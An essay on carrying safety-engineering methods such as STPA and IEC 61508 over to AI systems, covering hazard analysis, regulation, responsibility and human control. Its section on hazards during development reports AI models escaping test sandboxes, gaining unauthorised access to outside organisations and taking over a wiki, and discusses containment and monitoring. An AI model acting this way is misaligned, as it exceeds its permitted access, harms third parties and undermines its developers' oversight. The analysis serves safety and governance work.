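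*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) explains the four steps of Leveson's method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to software developers. First, analysts list the losses that matter, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that would prevent those hazards. Second, they diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to the controller. Third, they identify how each control action could be unsafe. Fourth, they look for reasons why each unsafe action might happen.

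At the plant, one control action is to take the shutdown function out of service for a test. The usual checklist gives these possibilities:

| How the action goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The agent never schedules the test |
| Incorrect | The agent names the wrong tank |
| Mistimed | The relief valve is away for repair on the same day |
| Wrong order | The technician disables the function before operators lower the pressure |
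| Too long | The job runs into the weekend, and the function stays disabled until Monday |
| Stopped early | The agent sends the technician elsewhere before the function is back in service |

The last step might reveal that a contractor records relief valve repairs in a separate system that the agent cannot read. The agent, the contractor's software and both technicians could all perform correctly, and the tank would still be unprotected. An analysis of only the agent's possible failures could easily miss this.

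STPA does not produce probabilities, however, so it can help analysts find the overlapping jobs but not decide whether one mistake in 365 risky weeks is acceptable. The criticism of traditional methods also applies only partly to IEC 61508, which requires analysts to consider misuse and treats a wrong specification as a systematic failure. The two approaches seem more compatible than some of the debate suggests, because a team can use STPA to write the hazard list and then calculate targets for the entries that allow it.

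STPA doesn't solve the problem of the missing purpose either. Analysts can draw the diagram for the plant because they know who issues permits and who reads the schedule. If they analyzed the model alone, they would have to leave the boxes for users, tools and supervisors blank, as in the traditional analysis.

### What hazard analyses of language models have found

Hong and colleagues tried STPA on a modest application, a ChatGPT assistant that recommends hiking trails, using GPT-4o to suggest entries at each step. They identified 20 kinds of stakeholder, including local businesses and the organisations that manage the trails, and 145 possible losses. They derived 1,159 hazards from these losses, which they merged into 50. Going through all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

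Some of the results were useful. Hong and colleagues say that without the analysis they would not have anticipated that the assistant might recommend a trail in dangerous conditions or through an ecologically sensitive area. They then designed safeguards for three hazards and used STPA to check the safeguards. They first planned to monitor the system with a dashboard that collected performance data, but the analysis showed that nothing in the design ensured that anyone would look at it regularly, or keep looking after too many alerts. It also showed that data scientists might upgrade the language model without checking how the new version worked with the trail database.

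The large number of hazards is weak evidence of their quality. One of the 50 is that the system lacks a central dashboard, which is a missing safeguard and not a condition that hurts anyone. The three hazards that Hong and colleagues pursued concerned personalisation, monitoring and withdrawal of consent, so they did not include the hiker sent out in a storm. A model can generate a thousand hazards for two dollars, so what is scarce is people with the judgement to pick the ones that matter. The example also included no comparison with a list from experienced safety engineers.

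In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined a more dangerous scenario, taken from the safety case by Korbak and colleagues. The analysis identified unsafe control actions, along with causes that a less structured analysis might overlook. Mylius recommends using STPA to check capability thresholds and model tests, not to replace them. Mylius also observes that the leading AI companies had published safety frameworks without describing in detail any structured way of finding hazards. A company that starts from a few well-known dangers has no obvious way to notice what it has missed.

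In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues applied STPA and an older method based on component failures to image generators. They found hazards both in the models and in how models, users and development teams affect each other.

If engineers use language models for hazard analysis, those tools need analysis too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model, two documents attributed to different model versions, and a report released while the tool still shows unresolved errors. Most of these are record-keeping failures, for which the lifecycle already has remedies such as version control. More worryingly, the paper also lists the possibility that someone could tamper with a system's description and so steer the analysis away from a real hazard.

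Each of these analyses covers a particular application or scenario. They are evidence that hazard analysis works for systems built on language models, but none fills in the right-hand column of the table for the model itself.

### Company frameworks and laws in late 2026

AI companies and legislators have meanwhile introduced duties that apply to the model's developer whatever customers do with the model.

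| Rules | Closest lifecycle duty | Lifecycle duty with no counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Stricter work as the danger rises, as with SILs | A tolerable accident rate |
| EU duties on systemic risk | Hazard and risk analysis | Allocation of safety functions within each deployment |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety plan and incident reports | Independent functional safety assessment |
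| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety plan and faster incident reports | Outside approval of a modified system |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audit | An assessment before the hazards are present |

Under a company framework, a model that reaches a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Anthropic treated the model as having reached its threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. As with a SIL, more danger calls for more rigour. But a SIL is calculated for a specific tank, whereas a capability threshold concerns what the model could do for anyone. The company also sets the threshold, decides whether a model has reached it, and can rewrite the framework. In the process industry, by contrast, the owner has to justify its choices to an inspector.

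The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks that could spread widely through society. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and tool use can help determine whether it belongs in this group, and developers must consider both when managing its risks. This comes close to a hazard analysis for agents, but the plant owner still has to discover the relief valve problem. The Act's separate rules for providers and deployers may not help if an agent that only plans maintenance falls outside the high-risk uses.

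California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, which the lifecycle standards do not. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Europe's voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). A developer operating in all three jurisdictions will probably work to the shortest deadline that applies.

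These laws target catastrophes. California's definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A burst tank that killed three technicians would not qualify, even if an agent's schedule had caused it. This threshold is reasonable if ordinary workplace safety law covers the plant, but it means nobody outside the plant has to ask what the model contributed.

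Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit as IEC 61508 defines it is less demanding than a functional safety assessment, because a developer could pass it by faithfully following a weak framework. At least one assessment of the tank must also take place before gas enters it, whereas a developer could release several models between annual audits.

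The value of an outside check depends on the evaluator's qualifications and independence. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on both, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers the same subject. IEC's tables of minimum independence could be a useful starting point for setting independence requirements.

### Hazards during development

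The lifecycle assumes that a system becomes dangerous when it goes into operation. An integrator can test the tank's shutdown program on a bench without gas, so a failed test hurts nobody. Campos and colleagues warned in 2025 that this assumption would not hold for AI, because a model could escape its developer's control even during training.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations in six of those runs. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic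 and the outside firm that provided the test environment had left them connected.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this was a systematic failure, and the rate depended on how often an exercise happened to lead a model towards the open connection. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found it in July. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of that month had not noticed anything. The case resembles the missing ground connection at Brazendale's chemical plant, which also did no harm at first.

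In lifecycle terms, the mistake was made at commissioning, when somebody should have checked that the finished test environment had no internet access, as required. The laboratory and its supplier also had not clearly agreed in writing who would do this, which is the gap that the car industry's interface agreements are meant to close. Anthropic acknowledges that checking all the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped. It has promised closer checks on its suppliers and says it will approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

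Developers need to know what a model can do before they can build a safe environment for testing it, but they run the tests to find that out. They also switch off some safeguards during these tests to measure the model's full ability. The test environment may then be the only remaining protection when people know least about the hazard.

One option is to design the environment without relying on any estimate of the model's ability or intentions, just as engineers design a machine guard for the worst the equipment could do. The OpenAI incident shows how difficult this is, because the models got out through a previously unknown flaw. A second, independent barrier would therefore be useful, such as a monitor outside the test environment that cuts the connection when it detects unexpected traffic. The model's own behaviour also matters. Anthropic reports that its newest model stopped once it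 recognised a real target, while an older one continued, but three incidents are too few to justify relying on such restraint.

### The European inquiries and the research exemption

These incidents have become an early test of the AI Act. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the European Commission first used its enforcement powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about safety, security and copyright. In September OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months. OpenAI filed an incident report with the EU, but The Next Web notes that nobody has explained which legal duty the report was meant to fulfil.

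By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office had found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient. One topic of the requests was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. As of 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of their yearly sales.

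It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the Hugging Face case outside the Act's reporting rules. The Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

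Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach does not give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks the Act needs an update if the exemption turns out to cover models that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that nobody should read the existing text as creating "a regulatory black hole" for such agents.

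The exemption has a sensible purpose, since most experiments endanger nobody and a university group should not need a compliance department to run one. It treats a product's release to the market as a rough sign that outsiders are exposed to it. This works for a pressure valve, which cannot leave the workshop by itself. IEC's rule better suits an agent that can reach other computers, because it requires an assessment before the hazards are present, whether or not anything is for sale. Applied to AI, that rule would require a developer to have its test environment assessed before first running a model that might be able to attack real systems. Smaller experiments could remain exempt.

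California law already requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and to send the state summaries of their assessments. But the developers still do the assessing themselves, and a break-in that steals a few passwords is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

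## Whether an allocation of tasks gives anyone control or responsibility

After its models broke into three outside organisations, Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This settles who will do the work, but not whether Anthropic owes those organisations compensation or how much blame it deserves. Assigning a task to a named engineer under a safety standard leaves the same questions open.

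### Four kinds of responsibility

*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) separates four senses of responsibility, adapting a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Its example is an imaginary crewless cargo ship. An operator on shore sees that the ship is about to hit another vessel, but the connection fails before the operator can change its course, and the ship switches to autonomous mode. It is raining hard, and poor maintenance has left salt on the camera lenses. The software fails to classify the other vessel in time, the ships collide, and several sailors die.

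| Kind | Test | Ship's owner | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Was the act or omission a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the collision? | Yes, through the dirty cameras | Yes, because no command to turn arrived |
| Role | Did the person's position come with a relevant task or duty? | Yes, to maintain the ship | Yes, to steer clear of other vessels |
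| Legal | In a negligence case, did the person breach a duty of care and so cause harm that the duty was meant to prevent? | Probably | Not for a command that the operator could not send |
| Moral | Could the person have chosen otherwise and foreseen the result? For blame, did they also fall short of a moral duty or standard of care? | Probably | Not for the missing command, but perhaps for failing to warn the other crew |

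The ship's software also helped cause the collision. Porter and colleagues argue that the software cannot be legally or morally responsible, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently, so any inquiry must go on to examine people and institutions. They expect a claimant's lawyer to prefer a case about the cameras, since tracing the software's error to a particular company's actions could be extremely complicated. The company that pays may therefore be the one whose mistake is easiest to prove.

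Lifecycle standards mainly assign role duties to named, competent people. Porter and colleagues stress that identifying who holds a duty does not settle who is liable or to blame, because liability and blame also depend on other conditions. They also propose that a fair duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. IEC 61508 makes duties much clearer, but it does less to stop a company from giving an engineer both a fixed release date and a duty to delay unsafe products.

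An assigned duty can still matter in court. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) explains that courts may use industry standards to decide what a careful company would have done, even if no law requires companies to follow them. A safety case can also become evidence, because it records who was supposed to control each risk. Strict product liability is an exception, since a manufacturer that was careful may still have to pay for a defective product.

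*Mind the gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2020) connects an engineering problem to an ethical and a legal one. The engineering problem is the semantic gap between the intended and the specified function. It can lead to a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the normal conditions for blame, and a liability gap, in which victims cannot get compensation in the normal way. If nobody could have foreseen that salt, rain and an unusual viewing angle would together make the ship's software fail, nobody had the knowledge that blame requires, and the sailors' families may struggle to prove negligence.

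These gaps may be smaller than they look. Salt on a ship's camera is foreseeable, and somebody decided to release software whose behaviour in such conditions was uncertain. That person should be able to explain why the remaining risk seemed acceptable, even if they cannot explain why the software misjudged this particular vessel.

### Does anyone understand the system well enough?

The tracing condition for meaningful human control requires at least one person who understands what a system can do and knows that others may legitimately blame them for its effects. Named duties, competence checks and independent assessment help to produce such people, and seem to be enough to meet the condition for the pressure tank.

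A research group at Delft University of Technology has tried to measure tracing in automated cars. Its method, described in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022), scores four aspects from 0 to 5: whether anyone or anything exerts operational control, whether a person is involved, how well that person understands the system, and how well they understand their own moral responsibility. The assessor takes the highest score that any person achieves on each aspect, and the lowest of these four results is the final score. A car that could drive itself or let a human drive scored 5 and 4 on the first two aspects but 2 on both kinds of understanding, so its final score was 2.

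The method can give too favourable a result because different people may supply the high scores. Suppose an engineer scores 5 for understanding the system but 1 for a sense of moral responsibility, while the manager who approves its release scores 1 and 5. If the other two aspects also score 5, the final score is

min(5, 5, 5, 5) = 5,

although neither person meets the tracing condition. Taking each person's lowest score first, and then the better of the two people, gives

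max(min(5, 1), min(1, 5)) = 1.

The second calculation fits the condition better, because the theory requires one person to have both technical expertise and moral awareness. A project under IEC 61508 could score low in the same way, since nobody needs to have read its whole chain of documents.

It is less clear how much understanding is enough, but requiring someone to explain every output of a neural network would be too strict. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown what the drugs do and who should avoid them. Similarly, the person who approves a pedestrian detector could know which conditions the tests covered, how often the detector missed people, and what protects pedestrians when it misses them. For a general-purpose AI model, the developer knows the test results and each customer knows how they will use the model, but often nobody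 knows both. A company that uses the model in a safety-related product could narrow this gap by requiring the person who approves the release to explain the main hazards and the model's known weaknesses to the assessor without a colleague's help.

Calvert suggests that certification can also contribute to tracing, because the certifier is a person with an identifiable role. Some writers have proposed certification as an alternative to meaningful human control, arguing that people make mistakes and a machine may do certain tasks better. Calvert sees the two as compatible, but acknowledges that engineers lack established methods for testing such systems rigorously and that it is hard to decide how well a system should perform. Without good tests, the person in the certifier's role would not understand the system well.

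### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. Hazard analysis gives one such reason, avoiding harm, a strong influence on the design. Neighbours, passengers and pedestrians bear some of the risk but normally take no part in the analysis.

This focus on harm is useful for a shutdown valve. If the valve also responded to the plant manager's wish to keep producing, it would protect people less well and be harder to test. The ordinary control system can respond to other reasons, as long as the shutdown function can override it.

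The separation is harder to maintain when one decision involves several reasons. In a simulation by members of the Delft group, an automated car learns to overtake a cyclist with two goals, driving safely and arriving on time. A hazard analysis can yield a minimum distance between the car and the cyclist, but it does not determine how long the car should wait before overtaking, which matters to the passenger, the cyclist and the traffic behind them. A company that follows only the safety standard leaves that choice to whoever tunes the software.

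The Delft group arranges reasons on a scale by how directly they bear on the system's behaviour. A driver's intention to overtake bears on it more directly than a society's wish for quiet streets. Santoni de Sio and colleagues think that deciding whose reasons should count is mostly a matter for society and that nobody should standardise the answer permanently. Their work concentrates on safety and human responsibility, and they acknowledge that a full ethical assessment of automated driving would also need to cover privacy and fairness.

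A lifecycle could at least give people affected by a system a way to object. Calvert reviews a design approach called contestable AI, in which users and other affected people can request human review and outsiders can examine how a system makes decisions. IEC's modification procedure could be a starting point, since a valid objection could trigger a request for change. In the pedestrian crossing example, residents of the new care home could then report that the lights change too quickly, so the town would not have to discover the problem by watching them cross.

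### Control without an operator

Santoni de Sio and colleagues believe that designers and institutions can control a system that has no operator. They point out that an operator may be present and legally liable but unable to steer the system because it acts too fast or produces too much information. They therefore consider direct command a poor test of control, and ask instead whether the system's behaviour reliably follows the reasons of the relevant people. By this test, a city has some control over automated cars if they all slow down when it lowers the speed limit near a school, even though no city employee operates them. The controllability rating in ISO 26262 reflects the older idea that someone at the scene must be able to correct the vehicle.

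Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, set a stricter condition for control. A person must take part in the system's ethically important decisions and have the expertise to judge them. Deciding only when and how to use the system is not enough, because nobody then controls what it does after deployment. Most duties in a lifecycle standard give people only this more distant kind of control.

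Albrecht and colleagues also doubt that adding an operator always helps. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on approves the system's decisions without controlling them. Even experts tend to give too much weight to a machine's advice. A supervisor often cannot follow an autonomous submarine's decisions in time, because water absorbs radio waves. They conclude that nobody should use fully autonomous systems where a responsibility gap would be unacceptable, as they think it may be with weapons. For cars or aircraft that have clearly proven safe, they accept that other forms of governance may be enough.

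The engineer who set the limit for the tank's shutdown valve at 2.6 bar seems to have meaningful control over it, because they decided in advance what the valve would do at every pressure. Taken strictly, their condition would mean that nobody has such control, since the valve closes without anyone's approval. Their argument is stronger for a learned component, because no engineer has decided in advance how it should respond to each situation. Designers can still limit where it operates, how fast it moves and what its guard permits. They then control how much harm it can do, but not which of the permitted actions it takes. How satisfactory this is depends on how much the choice between those actions matters, and it hardly matters when a warehouse robot is choosing between two empty aisles.

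Calvert describes a compromise from the debate on weapons. Its proponents distinguish three arrangements, in which a person confines the system to set limits, supervises it continuously, or makes all the critical decisions. Written rules then specify which arrangement applies to a given task and place. A safety team could write similar rules in the allocation phase, before the company decides how many operators it can afford. But such rules would not settle who is morally responsible. The Delft group says its theory can be used to identify who has some control, but not how much control a person needs before others may hold them responsible.

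### When a person is part of the safety system

IEC 61508 allows a person to form part of a safety system, such as an operator who reads a tank's pressure on a display and presses a button to close a valve. But the standard does not deal in detail with human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limits affect their work with machines. It therefore gives a team far more help with choosing a reliable valve than with designing a display that a tired operator can understand. The third edition seems likely to leave most human factors questions to outside guidance.

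Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, hold that operators have meaningful control if the technology, the organisation and their own abilities let them prevent accidents. This depends largely on having enough time. Johnsen and Park recommend an alarm guideline that limits operators to six high-priority alarms an hour, or ten minutes for each. The pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River took about two minutes to decide what to do, and the paper treats this as an exceptional minimum. It argues that nobody should blame operators who had less than three to ten minutes to understand a new situation.

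Suppose the tank's alarm sounds at 2.4 bar and the pressure rises by 0.05 bar a minute. The operator has

(2.6 − 2.4) ÷ 0.05 = 4 minutes

before the pressure reaches the shutdown limit. To allow ten minutes, the engineers would have to set the alarm at 2.1 bar. If the pressure often reaches 2.1 bar in normal operation, the operator will get frequent false alarms and may start to ignore them. The team should then give the operator little or no credit for reducing the risk and rely on the automatic shutdown.

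Johnsen and Park would start addressing such problems during design. The company would analyse each safety-critical task, decide whether a person or a machine should do it, and test the equipment with its future users, including in rare situations. It would assess both the operators' readiness and the technology's maturity. During operation, it would have to ensure that its suppliers protect their workers too, as Norwegian law requires in the oil and gas industry. After an accident, investigators would look for weaknesses in the design before concluding that human error was the cause. Johnsen and Park want an international standard for such investigations.

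These proposals draw on expert interviews, accident reports and established practice in aviation, which has an excellent safety record, but some of the numbers are less solid. Johnsen and Park say the common claim that human error causes 80% of shipping accidents has no scientific basis, yet they start by assuming that poor design causes 80% of accidents. The studies they cite put that share at 40% to 50%. Even that lower share is a good reason to do this work before installation.

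Calvert proposes a broader framework that companies in any industry could use. It relates the parts of a system to the people, organisations and processes that influence them, closely or from a distance. In related work on cars, drivers improve their control through training and experience, while designers and regulators do so by changing the system or its rules. The two proposals would complement each other in a lifecycle. A task analysis could show that an operator has too little time, and Calvert's framework could help identify who has the power to change that.

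### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral crumple zones* (2019), M. C. Elish described how the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame when the whole system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Other writers call someone who bears the legal consequences this way a "liability sink". If this happens often, a standard that carefully assigns a duty to an operator may mainly help others decide whom to punish.

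In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ryan and colleagues list seven factors that contributed to the crash. Four concerned Uber, which did little to monitor the safety driver's attention, analysed the risks poorly, had deactivated an automatic braking system and lacked a good safety culture. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, and it settled with the family, so no court tested its responsibility for any of the four. The driver, who had been distracted, pleaded guilty to endangerment.

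The driver neglected a duty and bears some blame. The objection is that she alone faced punishment for a failure to which others had contributed. Her job was also one that people do badly: watching a mostly reliable machine for long periods and reacting at once when it failed. A company can find this kind of problem before an accident if it checks whether people can perform each duty, as well as whether someone has been assigned to it.

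### Mapping responsibilities

Ryan and colleagues developed a method for finding and fixing problems in how tasks are allocated. A team of specialists lists the people, institutions and AI systems involved, their tasks, and what those tasks produce, such as a dataset or a warning, and draws a diagram connecting them. The team then uses prompts to examine each task, much as engineers do in a hazard analysis. A task may be missing, late, insufficient, duplicated or assigned to the wrong person, or the person may be overloaded. The team works out how each problem could affect safety and adds or reassigns tasks.

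In the diagram of the planned work at Uber, the software warns of a collision and the driver intervenes. A second diagram shows what happened. Uber's weak risk analysis contributed to software that kept changing its classification of Herzberg. Each change erased the record of her earlier path, so the software could not predict where she was going and warned too late. Uber also did too little to monitor the driver. These failures added to the burden on the driver, the last person able to prevent the crash.

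Ryan and colleagues also applied the method to software that some of them were developing for people with type 2 diabetes. The software predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, within six months. The analysis showed that nobody was assigned to check the general-purpose software tools used to build it. It also suggested that the doctor might have too much to do. In the published extract of the analysis, four of the seven entries rely on the doctor's expertise to catch errors or resolve disagreements. If checking a prediction took three minutes, a doctor with 24 ten-minute appointments would spend 72 of the 240 minutes on these checks, almost a third of the session, even though the software is meant to save time.

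*Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, a later paper by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, identifies another gap. The clinics had kept their records to treat patients, so nobody was responsible for collecting data to train the software. There were about 20 times as many records from less deprived patients as from more deprived ones. About 15% of the values were missing for the more deprived group, compared with 5% for the other, so the software could be less accurate for more deprived patients. The analysis considered fairness because biased data could also lead to injury. The paper makes the AI developer, who has the necessary skills, responsible for compensating for the bias, and recommends telling doctors about the remaining risk.

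The method seems good at finding unassigned and excessive duties, but it does not settle who deserves blame. In 2023 Ryan and colleagues described Uber's contribution to the poor risk analysis as only causal, because pressure to deliver may have left the staff little choice. On the same facts, the later paper holds the company answerable, meaning that others may reasonably ask it to justify its conduct, whether or not it then deserves blame. Ryan and colleagues believe their diagrams can reveal more than the grids companies commonly use to divide up work. They have received positive comments from experts but still want a formal study or a trial on a real safety case. Their work does not cover general-purpose models.

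### Many contributors

The diabetes records illustrate what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands". When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard even in principle to find anyone responsible for it. One missing blood test hardly affects the training data, but thousands can make the software unreliable for a whole group of patients.

But dividing work among more people does not necessarily reduce each person's responsibility. On the causal test that Porter and colleagues use, the owner of the crewless ship remains a cause of the collision no matter how many other companies also made mistakes. Very small contributions are a harder case. Asking one nurse to answer for biased software would be unfair and would fix nothing, so it makes more sense to ask whoever could see and correct the whole dataset. Thompson's remedies include assigning oversight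 to separate bodies and conflicting duties to different organisations. Independent safety assessment applies much the same idea.

### Compliance and judgement

People may also stop using their own judgement once they have completed the required documents. The law can encourage this. Ryan and colleagues note that a defendant can argue it would be unreasonable to hold someone liable if they diligently followed good safety practice. This defence is fair when good practice is well established, but experts have not agreed on what good practice is for machine learning, even though one database lists more than 400 AI standards. A company could faithfully follow a weak standard and gain some legal protection without making its product much safer.

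Better standards can reduce this danger by requiring reasons. A safety case, for example, must include an explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable. Porter and colleagues add that responsibility can mean a virtue, a readiness to care about future victims and take on work that nobody has assigned. Standards cannot create this virtue, and managers can discourage it, as happened at Uber, where some staff felt unable to raise safety concerns and fear for the organisation's survival created pressure to deliver. Requiring written reasons would probably not have helped them much.

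Aviation offers some protection for people in this position. EU law promotes a "just culture", in which front-line staff are not punished for decisions that fit their training and experience, although gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. Johnsen and Park recommend this approach for other industries because people are more likely to report mistakes if they do not expect blame. An AI company could extend the same protection to engineers who delay a release over a safety concern, even if the concern proves mistaken.
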